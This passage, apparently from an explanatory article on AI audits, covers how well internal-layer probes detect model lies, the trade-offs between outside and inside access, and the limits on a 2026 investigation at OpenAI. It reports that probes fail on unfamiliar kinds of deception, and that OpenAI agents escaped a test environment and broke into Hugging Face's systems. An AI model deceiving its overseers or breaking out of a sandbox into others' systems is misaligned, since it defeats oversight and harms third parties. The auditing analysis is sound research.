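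The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, accuracy fell from 99% to an average of 67%. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure to avoid harm, accuracy fell to about 50%. More training examples often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too. The probes had probably learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than lying in general. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on familiar kinds of lies would greatly overestimate how well it detects others.

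A regulator cannot use these results to determine exactly how much access to require. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and used artificial data, and other methods might achieve more with the same resources. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical probe would do worse.

### Secrecy, privacy and the terms of an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that rigorous audits need more than outside testing. The auditing game supports this, since the only team without inside access failed to find a hidden aim. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues also support it for detecting manipulation, and largely for detecting lies, but they suggest that outside testing can be enough to measure a gap between groups if the answers are genuine and numerous. The access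 a regulator demands should therefore depend on what it wants to find out.

Companies object that inside access could expose trade secrets and personal data, but outside testing carries similar risks. People have used ordinary questions to work out how a model is built, extract text from its training data, and train cheaper copies. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit the number of questions, although fairness audits need many. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably. It proposes asking only for comparisons between groups, which reveal less about the rest of the model.

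Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could negotiate over all three resources. A company that refuses to show its model's internal layers might allow many more questions instead. Their experiments suggest this would work well for measuring a gap and fairly well for detecting familiar lies, but not for detecting manipulated answers, because probes given only those answers did no better than guessing.

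Another compromise is to let evaluators work inside the company, where they can see more but may be less independent. The terms can be restrictive. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the only external investigation, in 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions, which both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
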